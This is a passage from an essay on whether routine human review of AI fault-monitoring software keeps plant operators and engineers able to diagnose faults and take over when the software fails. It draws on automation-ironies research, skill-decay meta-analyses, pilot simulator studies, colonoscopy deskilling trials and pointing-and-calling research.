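Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. In the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people who knew the outcome of a historical event judged it more predictable than people who did not know it did. Anyone who reads about Marshall knows which alarms mattered, but the controllers had seen column separation many times, and judging them fairly would require knowing how often that explanation had been right. An operator could test how clear the signs were by giving controllers from another company the alarm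 logs of real leaks, mixed with logs of harmless upsets, and asking when they would shut down.

Famous cases are also a poor sample. Investigators write long reports about disasters and almost none about ordinary days when a controller believed an alarm and shut the pipeline down. Two of the four main cases here involve FirstEnergy companies, so those two may reflect one employer as much as human review in general. None of the four involved a learned AI monitor. People might trust an AI's warnings more than they trusted the leak software at Marshall, or less if they can't see the reasons for the warnings.

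Operators could make their own records more useful by noting, for every fault, whether the software flagged it and whether a person found it independently. Statisticians use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate from such lists how many cases are on neither. If software finds A faults, people find B and both find M of the same ones, the estimated total is

A × B / M

The method assumes that the monitor and the person succeed or fail independently, so its estimate can be badly wrong when the same faults are hard for both. In the earlier table of 50 faults, the monitor caught 45, the person caught 30 and both caught 29. The formula estimates a total of about 46.6 faults. Together they found 46, so an operator would conclude that less than one fault remained, when the true number was 4.

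## Whether routine review preserves competence

When their alarm software stopped in August 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had less than two hours to notice the failure and manage their part of the grid from raw readings and phone calls. One argument for routine review is that it keeps people ready for such a failure, even if years of review find nothing the software missed.

Most of the reasoning comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by a British psychologist about control rooms and cockpits. Bainbridge wrote about operators who supervise a process minute by minute, not about weekly meetings, so the argument for routine review is a reconstruction:

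1. Automation will sometimes fail.
2. When it fails, people will have to take over.
3. People lose skills that they do not use.
4. Routine review exercises the skills they will need.
5. No cheaper form of practice works as well.

The first three steps of the argument for routine review support simulator training equally well. Only the last two favour review in particular, and they have the least evidence.

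### When people have to take over

Automation fails, as the incident records show, but people do not always need the skill to take over when it does. Bainbridge suggested automatic shutdown wherever stopping a process is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers cannot provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process. People still need the skill for processes that cannot simply stop, such as a power grid or an aircraft in flight, when faults develop slowly enough for a person to think about them.

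Operators usually take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual and have more to do. Bainbridge also noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to replace the automation has had no such preparation. A weekly review can't provide it, because much of the data is days old. At most, review can preserve longer-lasting knowledge of how the plant behaves, what its faults look like and how to narrow down their causes.

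### How fast unused skills fade

Bainbridge wrote that an experienced control-room operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched for years may have lost this skill, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, found that without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy within about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed within about 13 months. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month.

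At that rate, someone who practised every week would lose about 0.02 standard deviations between sessions, and someone who practised every three months about 0.24. If each session restores what has faded, four good sessions a year would keep people fairly close to their best, and the other 48 sessions in a weekly schedule would add little. This is a rough calculation from an average over very different tasks, but it suggests that skill decay does not by itself justify reviewing every week.

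*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower. It declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed. Diagnosis is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so it may fade faster than these figures imply.

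Airline pilots show a similar split. An experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center, published in 2014, had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. Their hand-flying held up well, although few regularly practised it without any aids. They had much more trouble with the mental work that the flight computer normally replaces. When they navigated without it, seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and only one finished without a significant error.

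The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare a faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit.

These results cast doubt on the idea that supervision preserves skill. Airline procedures require pilots to check the flight computer's work, and the pilots tested had spent about 73% of their flying hours in aircraft with one. The researchers had no earlier scores for them, so the experiment cannot show how much their skills had declined. But years of supervising the computer had evidently not kept most of them able to do its work themselves.

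How the pilots supervised the automation may have affected how well they kept their skills. An experimenter asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Active supervision may therefore preserve navigation skills that fade under passive supervision. But inattentive people may also navigate badly regardless of how they usually supervise.

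### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from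 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

The obvious objection is that other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, and suggested that doctors may have been rushed or tired. But these totals leave out screening colonoscopies, and Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed doctors to see other patients. Their total workload may therefore not have risen much.

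The suspension causes a different problem, because the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. The results with the AI switched on also point towards a change in patients, since the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. If the patients were comparable, the software did not make up for the lost skill even while it was running. A change in patients would explain both falls more simply, though the second could also be chance.

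*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and that detection of advanced growths did not fall. Osmani also doubted that experts could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. At a plant, a lost skill takes retraining, while someone who has got used to waiting for the software's marks might recover after a reminder and a few days of unaided work.

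van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that doctors may reasonably practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, provided that hospitals preserve the skills they would need without it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

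A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The figures are the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
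| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final result differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Budzyń and colleagues estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian result is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of that size, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The experienced doctors also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

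Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper offers a way to reconcile them. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the loss may be temporary. That would reassure hospital managers more than control room managers, who need to know how people perform in the first hours after the software fails. Pedersen and colleagues averaged up to 260 examinations per doctor after AI use ended, and that average could hide a bad first week.

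Japanese researchers who followed colonoscopies for three years also found no sign of deskilling. In *Reply to Henry and East*, they report that detection without AI did not decline, but they urge caution because the doctors used AI for some patients throughout the study. Pedersen and colleagues add that the doctors may have improved with experience over the three years.

### People who have never done the job by hand

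Bainbridge worried that operators in 1983 were relying on skills they had gained from earlier manual work, and that later generations would lack those skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term *never-skilling* for failing to develop a skill, as distinct from losing one. Review cannot preserve a skill that a new engineer never learned, so it would have to teach that engineer the skill.

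Experiments with beginners are mostly discouraging. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,222 people to do arithmetic or reading tasks with or without AI. People who lost access to the AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

How people use AI help seems to matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, particularly if they had done less of their own reasoning. People who found the puzzles hard may have asked for more help, which would explain some of the effect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises stronger evidence from high-school mathematics, where students given unrestricted AI help later did worse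 without it, but a tutor designed to guide students through the work largely avoided this harm. It also cites an experiment that found no later loss.

Doctors in training have done better than these students. The less experienced Norwegians did not get worse. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, although it compared only six people. A trainee using AI still has to search the bowel with the endoscope, whereas a student can copy an answer. A new engineer who receives finished AI reports is more like the student.

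### Which skill a review exercises

People get better at what they actually do in a review, and different kinds of review involve very different work:

| What the person does | Skill practised | Skill a takeover may need but the work leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Approves an AI's written summary | Judging whether an account is plausible | Finding the evidence and forming a diagnosis |
| Checks a flag against sensor data | Confirming or rejecting a suggested fault | Noticing a fault without a prompt |
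| Diagnoses from raw data, then opens the AI's answer | Noticing and diagnosing | Acting under time pressure |
| Inspects the equipment | Recognising faults by sight, sound and touch | Following the whole process from a control room |
| Runs the process by hand for part of a shift | Controlling it and keeping track of its state | Diagnosing rare faults |

Bainbridge argued that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent". Keeping a log does not guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer who signs off 50 AI summaries a week could therefore become quick at reading them and still not know what a failing bearing looks like on a vibration trend.

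Diagnosing a fault from raw data before reading the AI's summary is much closer to what an engineer would have to do without the software. It takes longer, but a team could do it for one report in 20 and read the summary first for the rest. The plant would also get a record of what people and software each found on their own, which would help it estimate how many faults both had missed.

Even raw data gives reviewers little practice if nothing is wrong with the equipment. In the earlier batch of 10,000 reports, people who read every unflagged report would see only five faults in over 800 hours. Bainbridge argued that people build working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and finding out whether they were right, but a reviewer who passes a report as normal usually never finds out whether that judgment was correct.

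### Cheaper ways to practise

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators would welcome this. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Short spells of manual work help people monitor automation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulated aircraft for three half-hour sessions while an automated routine monitored the engines. In the first 40 minutes, participants caught few of the routine's failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. When the routine took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than before. Monitoring improved both in the version where the researchers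 gave the task back to everyone and in the version where they gave it back only to people who were monitoring badly.

This experiment is good evidence that a period of manual work improves detection, but it does not show whether the same practice would preserve a skill over years. People don't lose the ability to watch an engine gauge in 40 minutes, so the ten minutes of manual work probably restored their attention.

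Airport security offers more evidence on practice over months. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells screeners whether they found it. Screeners see many more threats than they otherwise would and get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

A small amount of separate computer training improved screeners' skills. At two airports, screeners practised for about 20 minutes a week, or about 17 hours a year, on software that adapted to their weaknesses. Tests after three and six months showed large gains, especially in spotting home-made bombs, which screeners had at first found much harder to see than guns.

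A plant could do something similar with old fault records. At five minutes each, an engineer could diagnose 120 cases in ten hours. If half the cases contained faults, the engineer would diagnose 60 faults with immediate feedback, compared with five in 800 hours of routine review. Routine review would need some special advantage to be as useful for practice. It may have one, since real reports concern the engineer's own plant and include details that training cases leave out.

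Seeded faults can cause problems too. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected weapons look artificial, which may undermine the method. Screeners could learn to spot the editing instead of the weapon, and engineers could do the same with a fault pasted into a vibration trend. Bainbridge also advised against making the automation fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A plant can avoid this loss of trust by explaining afterwards that it inserted the fault and hid the monitor's flag.

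Operators usually practise running a process in an emergency on simulators. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a plant behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one, which is expensive. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of responses to particular failures. This advice is consistent with a result from the NASA experiment, in which pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better with the failed instruments than those who did not, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

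Hospitals could also schedule practice without AI, in routine work or in simulation, and keep separate records of how well people perform with and without it, as van de Sande and colleagues propose. The records are a good idea because a plant that only measures people and software together cannot tell whether the people are getting worse. But the Polish study does not clearly support the practice itself, because the doctors there already worked without AI in 47% of examinations after AI was introduced. If they did lose skill, regular unaided work had not prevented it. Practice without AI may need to include feedback on what people missed, which the Polish doctors did not get from ordinary unaided examinations.

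### The case against ritual

Reviews can continue for years because they reassure people, whether or not anyone learns from them. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued more generally that audits often examine an organisation's controls and records more than the work itself, and that organisations then reshape their work to make it easy to audit. An audit can therefore give people confidence in the work without properly testing whether that confidence is justified.

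Drew Rae and David Provan (2019) apply similar reasoning to safety in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They distinguish what organisations do in the name of safety, such as meetings, forms and audits, from how safe the operational work is. They argue that much of this activity serves to reassure colleagues or show outsiders that the organisation takes safety seriously, and that its effect on accidents is often assumed.

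A weekly review is easy to document and hard to test. Managers may treat a full attendance record as proof that staff could cope without the software, and then cut the simulator sessions that would have shown otherwise. The review also takes time that staff could use for practice. Five people who meet for an hour a week use about 260 hours a year, enough for each to practice for around 50 hours.

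Neither work measured whether people keep their skills, however. Routine review is also more likely to happen than better forms of practice, because busy teams tend to postpone training that has no fixed place in the week. This is a good reason to keep the scheduled time but change what people do in it.

### What pointing and calling shows

The Japanese safety routine of *pointing and calling* suggests that repetition need not become mindless. A worker looks at a valve, says aloud that it is open, points at it and calls "OK!" Railway staff in Japan do the same with signals and speed indicators. The Japan Times (2008) describes 1994 research by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, in which people doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions with no special precautions and 0.38 when they both pointed and called, a fall of 84%. *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness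 of "finger-pointing and call"* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996) appears to report the same research.

There is less evidence from working railways. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right*, New York's subway adopted pointing in 1996, and its operator reports that within two years fewer trains were stopping in the wrong place. This is encouraging, but other changes could have contributed.

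It is also uncertain why the routine of pointing and speaking works. *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007) lists four explanations: pointing directs attention, using several senses makes the check more reliable, speaking and moving keep people alert, and the short delay prevents hasty responses. At the time, only the last had any experimental support.

The benefit of pointing and calling may not extend to reading and remembering, which are closer to what a reviewer does. In *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese paper on the method and memory, Takahashi and Haga note that industrial plants also use it when staff read written instructions, and that earlier research had not shown that it helps there. Kajita's 2017 bachelor's thesis, *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, found fewer errors under time pressure but no improvement in memory. A student project is weak evidence, but it is one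 of the few tests of whether people retain anything after the check.

A rule does not guarantee that people follow the routine. For a master's thesis, *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, Hamaguchi (2021) watched 70 tasks on an Osaka building site in which workers were supposed to use pointing and calling, and never saw anyone do it.

Pointing and calling therefore offers reasonable support for fixed routines in simple checks, but little evidence about whether they preserve the ability to diagnose a fault. Reviewers could adopt its requirement for a separate, visible response to each item. An engineer could write "normal" or a suspected fault beside each trend before opening the AI's verdict. That would be harder to do absent-mindedly than signing one form for the whole week, and colleagues could later check the answers.

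### Forms of review that could preserve skill

Review could plausibly preserve diagnostic skill if reviewers work from raw data, commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's, see faults often enough to learn from them, and find out whether they were right. Regular inspections of the equipment could do the same for faults that people recognise by sight or sound. A team that only approves AI summaries meets none of these conditions, except by chance. Desk review of any kind is unlikely to preserve the ability to run a plant by hand, which takes practice on the controls or in a simulator.

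None of the studies described here followed plant engineers, track inspectors or grid operators to find out whether regular review keeps them competent. A utility could test this by randomly assigning engineers to approve AI summaries, to diagnose from raw data first, or to spend the same amount of time on old fault cases. After six months and again after a year, all the engineers would diagnose unfamiliar faults without the software, and some would also manage a simulated plant after the software failed without warning. Scoring the first hour separately would help show whether any loss of skill is temporary, a possibility the colonoscopy studies did not rule out.

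The trial would need to be long enough for differences in skill to show. At 0.08 standard deviations a month, people with no practice would be about half a standard deviation behind people with fully preserved skills after six months, and about one standard deviation behind after a year. Detecting the gap would take nearly 70 people per group at six months, but fewer than 20 at one year. The difference between two kinds of review would probably be smaller than either gap, so the trial would need more people, drawn from several utilities. It should include recent recruits as well as veterans, because testing only people who once did the job by hand would not show whether review can teach it.
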